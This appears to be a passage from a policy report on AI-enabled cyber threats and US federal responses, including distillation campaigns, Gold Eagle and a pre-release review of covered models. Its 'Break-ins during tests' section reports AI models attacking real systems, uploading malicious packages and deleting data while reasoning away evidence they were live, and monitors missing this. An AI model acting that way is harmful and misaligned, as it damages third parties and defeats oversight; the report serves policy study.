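| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic has measured, with nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over the two weeks Anthropic counted. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved answers from Claude to train on.

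Zhipu's campaign was much smaller but matters more for cyber policy. Before releasing its model GLM 5.3, the company set out to copy American models' hacking skills, using exercises it had built from public lists of vulnerabilities. It tried Claude Fable 5 first but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 therefore diverted the copying to other models without ending it.

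Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model's general reasoning can help a rival model gain dangerous cyber abilities, even when the copied exchanges contain little about hacking. A filter that blocks only hacking questions would not stop this kind of copying.

The counts show how hard these companies tried, but measuring how much they gained would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the two, which only the companies could do. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses. Its account of Moonshot does not quite match Michael Kratsios's accusation in July, which concerned Fable. In the ten days that Anthropic describes in detail, the vast majority of Moonshot's requests went to Opus models.

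Delaying a model's public release seems to protect it against distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the public cannot use, though it may have missed some. A delay does not protect against theft of the parameters, because they are stored on the developer's servers whether or not the model is on sale.

### Break-ins during tests

Developers test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a practice target, usually with the safeguards off so that they can measure its full ability. If the test computer can reach the internet, the model can attack somebody else's systems instead. Four American developers have disclosed break-ins of this kind since July.

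Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI was the first to disclose a case, the Hugging Face hack, on July 21. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report that Meta and Google confirmed similar cases.

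The most detailed account, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, covers four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Each model was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, took place in January, but Anthropic found it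 only in August. It then searched about 481 million records of tests and training and found no other case as severe.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

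Anthropic then built a simulated version of the test to compare models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real systems, because the newer models attacked only after writing that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, is investigating the original incidents.

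In tests of monitoring software, Anthropic's newest live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. If a rule only required developers to monitor their models, they could therefore comply and still have a system that fails in this situation.

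Delaying public release would not have prevented any of these break-ins, since they did not depend on public access. A longer review might even increase the risk if more organisations ran models with the safeguards off. Incidents also happen in government testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), AISI reported an incident in its own testing on August 4, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Isolating tests and monitoring them as they run would do more to prevent such cases than changing the release date.

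### Weaknesses in cryptography

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key and to check that the bank is genuine. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the most common systems, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and reversing it means recovering those primes from the result. Anyone who finds a fast way to do that might be able to read private messages or forge a signature, even if the software has no bugs.

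Claude Mythos Preview had found such shortcuts by July. It significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

The discoveries behind this week's warnings concern cryptography that is already in use. Anthropic and OpenAI say in their joint statement that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which the US government chose to withstand future quantum computers. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but they will move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years sooner than planned.

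They have not named the affected algorithms. According to Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another common public-key method) is affected. Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) reports that the research did not break the version of RSA that online finance uses. Both accounts can be true if the discoveries make attacks easier but still impractical.

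Britain's NCSC confirmed on December 3 that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. He also said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Outside cryptographers cannot yet judge how large the weaknesses are, or how soon someone else might find them.

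Some early coverage confused the discoveries with a separate Anthropic paper. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, linked the NSA's warning to that paper, which slightly weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards. Whitehouse and the companies say the paper is unrelated to the discoveries. It still matters for the move to new encryption, because Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in those standards over the long run, although it found no practical way to break them. Organisations therefore need systems that let them replace the cryptography again later.

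The NSA (2026) warned on December 2 that delay in adopting new encryption "exposes sensitive information". One reason is that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later, and new encryption cannot protect what they have already copied. Otto notes that Trump moved the federal deadline for adopting it from 2035 to 2030 earlier this year.

Withholding a model can keep people from using it to find the same weaknesses, and both companies are strengthening their safeguards to prevent such use. But the weaknesses remain until everyone replaces the affected cryptography, and researchers elsewhere can look for them with other models. A 30-day review is also much shorter than the replacement process, which may take federal agencies until 2030.

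The table lists the main measures against each threat. The last row includes Executive Order 14412, which the NSA (2026) cited in September for its own post-quantum measures.

| Threat | Main measures | What a delayed release could do |
|---|---|---|
| Models that find and exploit vulnerabilities | Voluntary federal review; early access for defenders; Gold Eagle; CISA's patching deadlines | Give defenders time to find and patch flaws |
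| Attacks by states and criminals | Prosecutions; developers' monitoring and account bans; CISA's help for hospitals, banks and utilities | Keep new abilities from attackers for a time, but not stop attacks with models already on sale |
| Copying of American models | NSPM-11, on protecting models and data centres; export controls; developers' checks on accounts | Prevent distillation by outsiders, but not theft of parameters |
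| Break-ins during tests | Isolated test systems and live monitoring; internal controls and audits under the September joint commitment | Nothing, and more testing could add to the risk |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | Move to post-quantum standards under Executive Order 14412 and NSA guidance | Slow their rediscovery, but not remove them |

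## Federal programmes for finding and fixing software flaws with AI

Gold Eagle is the administration's main attempt to use AI's ability to find software flaws to help defenders. Many people now scan the same widely used programs with AI models, so maintainers receive repeated reports of the same flaw, along with reports of flaws that do not exist. The problem is worst in open-source software, where anyone can read and reuse the code and volunteers often maintain it. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that these volunteers felt overwhelmed by AI-generated reports, some of them startlingly accurate. Gold Eagle is meant to sort the reports, send the serious ones to people who can write a patch, and keep everyone from scanning the same code.

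The government would use its existing authorities and resources to do this "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). Those authorities do not let it make anyone outside government take part.

### One flaw's route through Gold Eagle

The hospital program that opens scanned images without checking their size might get its faulty lines from an open-source library, and a researcher might find them with an AI model.

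The researcher can report the flaw to Gold Eagle, to the library's maintainers or to nobody. In guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA describes Gold Eagle as a channel for AI-enabled reports. For traditional disclosure, CISA tells people to keep using the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a web platform where finders, coordinators and software makers work on a flaw together. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has run VINCE since 2020.

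Accounts of this first step conflict. In July, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the place where anyone could file a report with Gold Eagle. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) instead says that Gold Eagle filters reports before they reach VINCE. The second account is probably right, because it follows a fact sheet that CISA published a month after the launch.

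Reporting flaws carries some legal risk. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer fraud statute. But K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that this is only a policy. Any administration can change it, and it does not stop a company from suing. If a company reports a flaw in its own product, a regulator or plaintiff might use the report against it. The 2015 information-sharing law offers protection from liability and public records requests, but only under certain conditions. K&L Gates cautions that sending a report through a university's platform may not count as sharing it with the federal government.

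The law was also close to expiring at the launch, having been extended only to September 30. A senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal, according to The Record.

Gold Eagle's software then compares the report with others to remove duplicates and tries to confirm that the flaw is real. The official said closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help hunt for flaws. It is less clear which models check the incoming reports, or how often they are wrong. Cybersecurity Dive found that by mid-August the government had said very little about how the clearinghouse would work.

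CISA and CERT/CC already share a method for ranking confirmed flaws, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts them by urgency without giving them a numerical score. A flaw in a library that hundreds of hospitals use should rank well above the same flaw in an obscure game. Two weeks after the launch, however, K&L Gates noted that the administration had not explained how Gold Eagle would set priorities, how companies could join, or what confidentiality they could expect.

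If the report meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure, it becomes a case in VINCE, where CERT/CC can bring in the library's maintainers. CERT/CC has coordinated disclosures since 1988, but the chain of command is newer and more unusual. The Pentagon sponsors the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, and such centres can work for other agencies only under limited authorities. K&L Gates therefore asks under what legal authority the Treasury directs the institute's work.

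The maintainers decide whether and when to write a patch. They may get help from a team of industry and government engineers who, the official said, would triage, rank and fix flaws. The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, though Anthropic had said it would join. It also did not say which agency would oversee daily operations, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

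Once a patch exists, the hospitals and scanner makers that use the library must be told about it. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to share vulnerabilities with affected organisations without leaking them. Hospital technicians then install the patch when they can. CISA can set patching deadlines only for civilian federal agencies, which includes hospitals run by the Department of Veterans Affairs but not private ones.

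### The services that already existed

The federal government already paid for several systems that track software flaws, and Gold Eagle does not replace any of them. The best known is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, which gives each publicly disclosed flaw a standard number so that people know they are discussing the same one. The main difference is that the CVE list and the National Vulnerability Database mostly help people deal with flaws that are already public, while Gold Eagle and VINCE handle flaws that may still be secret.

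| Service | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | MITRE, a non-profit with federal funding | Gives each disclosed flaw a standard number |
| National Vulnerability Database | NIST | Adds details to CVE entries, such as severity and affected products |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | CISA | Lists flaws that attackers have already used |
| VINCE | CERT/CC, for CISA's disclosure programme and others | Coordinates the repair and disclosure of individual flaws |
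| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Sorts AI-generated reports in bulk and passes some to VINCE |

VINCE was six years old at the launch, but CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that officials described it as a new platform they had developed with the Software Engineering Institute. The new parts are the bulk sorting in front of VINCE and the arrangement between the agencies, so the White House's claim of a "new operational model" looks somewhat inflated.

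If Gold Eagle works, it will also send more flaws to the public lists, which are already under strain. American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reports that experts at a security conference in the spring warned that the CVE system was buckling under AI-driven threats, outdated infrastructure and fights over funding. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a proposal to write CISA's part in the system into law through the annual defence bill, after a contracting failure in 2025.

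### Would it make repairs faster?

The White House has not backed its claim of unprecedented speed with numbers. Its launch announcement gave no figures for the flaws that Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or helped to patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that the government should record a baseline now, or "nobody will ever know if this helped". A useful baseline might be the median times from report to patch and from patch to installation before July, which could be compared with later times for the same kinds of software. The number of reports received would not show whether flaws were being fixed faster.

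Several specialists doubt that Gold Eagle is aimed at the slow part of the process. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is a bit outdated, because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from invented ones as they learned to use Mythos and similar models. Coordinating the scanning may not save much effort either. Moussouris said that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, and that a more realistic gain would be to stop federal agencies duplicating each other's scans.

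The delays come after a flaw is found. Volunteer maintainers cannot keep up with fixes, some commercial vendors fix the wrong flaws first, and operators often do not know which software libraries their equipment contains. In March the security firm Mandiant estimated that the average patch came seven days after the first exploit. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, an open-source logging tool, and CISA and industry took months to find and fix the affected software.

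But intelligence agencies' knowledge of which sectors foreign hackers are studying is also the best argument for a federal clearinghouse. Volunteer maintainers and private programmes don't have that knowledge. The government could use it to tell a volunteer who maintains an image library which of forty reported flaws to fix first, and to tell hospitals what to do in the meantime. Lorenc called this "a really important role for the government". Moussouris also saw real value in the government checking reports and routing fixes to everyone affected, if it does so well.

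Capacity is the harder problem. Moussouris said that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months for human review. For the hospital's flaw, that delay would be worse than having no clearinghouse if the researcher was relying on Gold Eagle and had not told the maintainers directly. CISA plans more automation and said it would "adapt and create new tooling" as the volume grows, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*. That should help with duplicate reports, but it helps less when a maintainer disputes a report or five vendors have to agree on a publication date.

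Gold Eagle also cannot force anyone to fix a flaw. This seems a serious weakness when a large software company delays a patch for commercial reasons. It matters less with volunteers, because an order would not give them more time, and some would probably abandon their projects. They need engineers to help them, so the size of the repair team the official described may matter more than any legal power.

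Companies might also keep flaws to themselves. Shane Barney, a former security chief at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies have few details about what protection they would get for reporting flaws, and may hesitate most when a flaw has no fix yet. A clearinghouse needs reports of those flaws most. Barney wants Congress to add stronger protections for companies that report them.

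Moussouris called a central collection of unpatched vulnerabilities "a juicy target for adversaries", because one break-in would yield what an attacker could otherwise get only by hacking more than a thousand separate projects. The collection also becomes more valuable to steal the longer reports wait in the queue. K&L Gates sees an advantage in using a federally funded research centre, because the rules for such centres bar conflicts of interest and keep companies' data away from competitors. But those rules do little to stop foreign intelligence services. It would help more to keep the collection small by deleting technical details after repair and leaving routine flaws with the maintainers.

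Some critics would rather not have Gold Eagle at all. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding firm Corridor, said that the private sector was already doing the job well, and several industry groups have started their own clearinghouses. Stamos also pointed out that Congress gave CISA the task of spreading warnings, and he wants the government to rebuild that agency instead. Moussouris objected to the Treasury's leadership because researchers and vendors have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and have working relationships with CISA. The Treasury may have been chosen because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos, according to Cybersecurity Dive. CISA responded to the charge of duplication by saying that Gold Eagle supplements the private programmes and that the agency is helping to run the clearinghouse.

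Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* makes the more fundamental criticism that the government and most private organisations still lack basic processes for handling reports. A clearinghouse can do little for a company that has nobody to read the messages it sends. The day after the launch, CISA, the NSA and agencies from Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on how software makers should receive and fix reported flaws, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. The guidance is sensible, but following it is voluntary too.

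### The other duties in section 2

CISA's directive of June 10 is the only part of the programme that can force agencies to install fixes. It combines two older directives and lets agencies delay low-risk repairs so they can make urgent ones sooner, according to CISA (2026). HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria agencies use to judge each flaw: whether outsiders can reach the affected system, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do. The three-day deadline applies to the most dangerous cases, which ExecutiveGov describes as exposed, exploited and automatable flaws that give an attacker full control.

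This fits poorly with the purpose of the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which is to find flaws before attackers do. A flaw that nobody has exploited does not meet the second criterion, so an agency may get more than three days to install the patch, even though Mythos Preview could turn newly published flaws into working exploits within hours. CISA could fix this by shortening the deadline for flaws that its clearinghouse ranks as urgent. Shortening the deadline for every flaw would probably not work, because agencies have limited staff and, as CISA officials wrote in a blog post quoted by CyberScoop, "defenders are already struggling to keep up".

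Agencies had 60 days, until August 9, to revise their procedures. They have until December 7 to meet the new timelines, so it is too early to judge whether the directive works.

It is harder to tell how far CISA has helped small operators get AI-enabled defensive tools. The pilot that Cairncross's office runs for rural hospitals is a start, but a pilot reaches only a few places. On July 29, nearly four weeks after the deadline, K&L Gates still wrote only that rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities "may see" wider access to such tools. That is weak evidence of delay, since a law firm would not necessarily know what CISA had offered individual hospitals, banks or utilities.

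These operators also lack staff, as well as access. A utility with one technician could find more flaws with a better scanner and still have nobody free to install the patches. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, thinks Gold Eagle could put towns and small utilities on a more equal footing by giving them context about which flaws matter. This may help them more than direct access to a frontier model, because it leaves them with fewer decisions to make.

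Trump's instructions on grants and hiring were more modest. Even if the Office of Management and Budget finds that existing grants can pay for this work, agencies still have to award the money. The Tech Force's figure of ten recruits dates from the day of the signing and doesn't include any later hiring.

### CISA's lost staff

Much of this work falls to CISA, but the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the administration cut the agency's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. CISA had also had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump took office, and the White House had proposed cutting its budget by a further $700 million. In October its vulnerability response chief, Lindsey Cerkovnik, was preparing to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

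The losses were already affecting AI policy before Trump signed the order. In May, Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported that CISA had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. Nick Andersen, its acting director, joined early calls with technology companies but had little influence on the response, according to one source. Another source, from industry, complained that CISA's employees no longer seemed able to work with companies as freely as before.

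The cuts have not stopped CISA from writing rules. It issued the directive eight days after the signing and its Gold Eagle guidance in August. Lisa Perdelwitz of the research firm IANS worried that CISA might build programmes that are "administratively complete" but do not work well, which is harder to see from outside. A short-staffed agency can publish a directive on time, but it needs experienced people to call a utility, find out what software it runs and help it recover from a failed update.

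CISA could use AI to replace some of the missing labour, and sorting duplicate reports would be a good first task. At a conference in August, Andersen called for "ruthless prioritization", meaning that organisations should spend their limited time on the flaws most likely to harm critical systems. In November, the agency's acting chief told senior leaders to consider a new set of priorities in every decision (Geller, 2026, *CISA sets operational priorities for partnerships, risk assessments and systemic action*). The priorities included partnerships, which suggests that the agency knows its partnerships have weakened.

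### The White House task force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), it will coordinate federal work on AI to keep the United States in the lead, as well as the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations.

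Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group. Trump also named Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have, so it may be able to settle disputes between agencies or only discuss them.

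None of the four comes from CISA, the Treasury or the Office of the National Cyber Director, which together do most of the civilian defensive work under the June order. Geller (2026) noted CISA's absence in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, the day after the announcement. A month later the agency was still missing from public discussions of the group, and experts told Geller (2026), for *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators as a result.

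CISA may be contributing in private, and a group that reports to the president could get CISA money or staff it could not get alone. Kupor's office also oversees federal hiring, one of CISA's greatest needs. But a water utility that wants advice on an AI-discovered flaw now has to work out whether to call the Treasury's clearinghouse, CISA, its own regulator or a task force under the intelligence director. Most small utilities have never dealt with that task force.

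## The "covered frontier model" and the voluntary review before release

Section 3 of Trump's Executive Order 14409 is meant to allow time for software repairs before a powerful model is released to everyone. The government would get the model first, followed by a group of chosen defenders. Trump gave the Treasury, the Pentagon and Homeland Security until August 1 to build a test for deciding which models are powerful enough to qualify, and to design a voluntary review for them.

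### How a model becomes covered

Section 3(a) of Trump's order, as published in the Federal Register, requires the departments to build a classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for scoring models, to measure "advanced cyber capabilities", and to choose the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials, none of whom can veto it. The order does not otherwise define the term, as Protect Democracy (2026), a nonprofit suing for more details, points out in its complaint.

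There is no appeal procedure. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should get a written explanation and a chance to appeal to another authority, as companies do in aviation and pharmaceuticals.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so the order's text would not apply to a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws.

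The government has sensible reasons to classify the benchmark. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which attacks American officials worry about most. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify. De Mooy notes that export rules have for decades included public limits, such as the key length of encryption software or the speed of a processor, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A company could use those limits to check whether the rules applied. Under the June order, officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may train a model and plan its launch before it learns whether the model is covered.

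### What happens in the 30 days

Under Section 3(b), a developer can choose to ask the government whether a model under development is covered, to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and to help officials select the trusted partners that will get the model early.

In the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is itself a trusted partner. It gets access first, followed by the chosen organisations and then the public. Many accounts get this wrong. Fortune (2026), for example, describes a review of up to 30 days before models "launch", which suggests that the public gets the model when the review ends.

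Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron at the end of 2026 and takes every voluntary step. The sequence might look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step | Limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | The developer asks the government whether Heron is covered | None |
| January 18 | The NSA's director decides that it is | No deadline for the decision |
| February 1 | The developer gives the government access | No more than 30 days before partners get the model |
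| Mid-February | The developer and officials agree on a list of trusted partners | No criteria beyond promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure |
| March 3 | The partners get Heron | End of the 30 days |
| April 14 | The developer releases Heron to the public | No minimum or maximum wait |

In this example, Heron goes on sale to the public 72 days after the government got access, six weeks later than the March 3 date implied by the common misreading. The six weeks are only an illustration, because the order sets no length for the partner stage, which could last a day or a year.

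The order of events in January is also unclear. The NSA has to run its benchmark before its director can decide, so either the developer provides some access before February 1 or the test uses up part of the 30 days. According to Axios, officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes the results more accurate, since late training can change what a model can do, but the developer then learns whether its model is covered when a delay would be most disruptive.

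De Mooy adds that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She wants release to proceed by default after a fixed period unless officials invoke a specific legal authority to restrict the model. Since section 3(c) rules out a mandatory licence, the order itself would not stop the developer from releasing Heron to everyone on March 3 or on January 4.

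### Other ways to draw the line

The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that federal rules previously used computing power to identify the models that mattered. Biden's order, which is no longer in force, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same number to define a frontier model and adds stricter duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development* reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, uses the same revenue test. The European Union's AI Act has a lower computing threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

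| Test | Where it applies | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Biden's 2023 order, SB 53, the EU's AI Act | Very large training runs, before they start | Smaller, more efficient models; abilities added cheaply after training |
| The developer's revenue | SB 53's stricter duties, the draft Great American AI Act | Companies that can afford to comply | Dangerous models from small or new companies |
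| Measured cyber ability | Executive Order 14409 | Any model that is good at hacking, whatever its size | Other dangers; abilities that testers fail to bring out |

Computing power is easy to measure and depends on expensive hardware, which is hard to hide. But a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to a model's abilities as training methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ model with 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the American threshold but still above the European one. De Mooy also points out that developers can structure their training to stay below a threshold, or add abilities afterwards with very little computing. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards the total, but this helps only if the fine-tuning uses a lot of computing.

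A revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. When a law requires a developer to meet both a revenue test and a compute test, as SB 53 does for its stricter duties, a developer that falls below either threshold is exempt. A startup with no sales could therefore train the world's best hacking model and avoid those duties.

Measured ability is the closest of the three to what the government is worried about, but it is also the hardest to apply, because a tester with a week may find less than attackers with a year. The threshold also has to keep up with the technology, or it will eventually cover ordinary coding assistants. But if the NSA raises it with each new record, a model will stop being covered because a better one exists, even though it can do as much damage as before.

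De Mooy would screen models by computing power or some other public measure, so that developers know when to expect a review, and would keep the detailed hacking tests classified. This seems better than either method alone. The NSA would still need a way to review a small model that turned out to be surprisingly good at hacking.

### CAISI's tests and the NSA's

Some developers had agreed to federal testing before Trump signed the order. Under arrangements announced in May, they regularly give CAISI pre-release versions of their models, and its researchers evaluate them for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous behaviour, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology firm, counts five such agreements and treats them as separate from the executive order.

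CAISI tests for more dangers than the NSA's benchmark does, but it cannot decide that a model is covered. The NSA's director can make that decision without consulting NIST, CAISI's parent, although the departments must consult it when they develop the benchmark and the framework. The order also has no provision for using CAISI's results, so a developer might have to submit the same model to both CAISI and the NSA.

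The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging a model's hacking ability because its staff know from classified work what foreign hackers can do. But the agency would also have its own uses for a model that is good at breaking into foreign networks. The order subjects the government's access to "use" requirements, which presumably limit what officials may do with a model during the 30 days. The White House has kept the framework containing these requirements secret.

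Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has proposed a civilian-led system, told Nolan that oversight belongs in an agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). CAISI might have provided such oversight before it stopped publishing. De Mooy attributes that change to an instruction the administration reportedly gave days after the signing.

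### The framework of August 2026

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented on a draft of the framework in late July, and White House staff went over the final version with companies in a closed meeting on August 4. Meta and Nvidia also attended. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present for the discussion of the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details.

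Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that the framework covers closed-source models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" and "national security risks", and that neither term is clearly defined. This differs from Trump's order, which set a test of cyber ability alone, while "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The order also made no exception for open-weight models, which the framework exempts. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported this exemption.

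During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several agencies would take part. It was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved in mid-October.

In August, sources defended the secrecy to the Daily Signal, citing national security and the fact that the framework was still evolving. Neither reason justifies withholding the whole document. Officials could remove sensitive passages, and governments regularly publish rules that they later revise. Neil Chilson, who also criticised the 90-day draft, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works".

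Secrecy also favours the companies that have seen the rules. They can plan a launch around the review, while a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will need one. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. An administration could also abuse its power to choose trusted partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical in which an administration gives the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denies it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but outsiders could not easily find out because the lists are secret.

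Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration on August 4, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026). In the letter, posted by the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026), they asked the administration to explain within 30 days the standards and legal authorities for restricting a model. They wanted the explanation to be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary.

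On September 9, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right urged the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They praised the administration's work on AI but insisted that the rules for reviewing models "must be public", in a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group that helped lead the effort.

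Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that Trump ordered secrecy only for the benchmark, not for the review period or the selection of partners. A White House official seemed to concede the point in August, telling Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

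The government nevertheless refused on October 30 to release anything, despite an agreement it had reached with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes 30 records, 60 pages in all:

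| Records withheld | Pages | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 |
| 27 emails and a Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | June 25 to September 17 |

The list shows that officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. They also referred to access to "a covered model", which suggests that the government has treated at least one model as covered, though it will not say which. When Protect Democracy asked for the framework's legal basis, the government identified only one record, the May draft, and withheld it as privileged.

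The government cited a national security exemption as one of its grounds for withholding the framework. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so its use is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the matter by November 6.

### Hard cases

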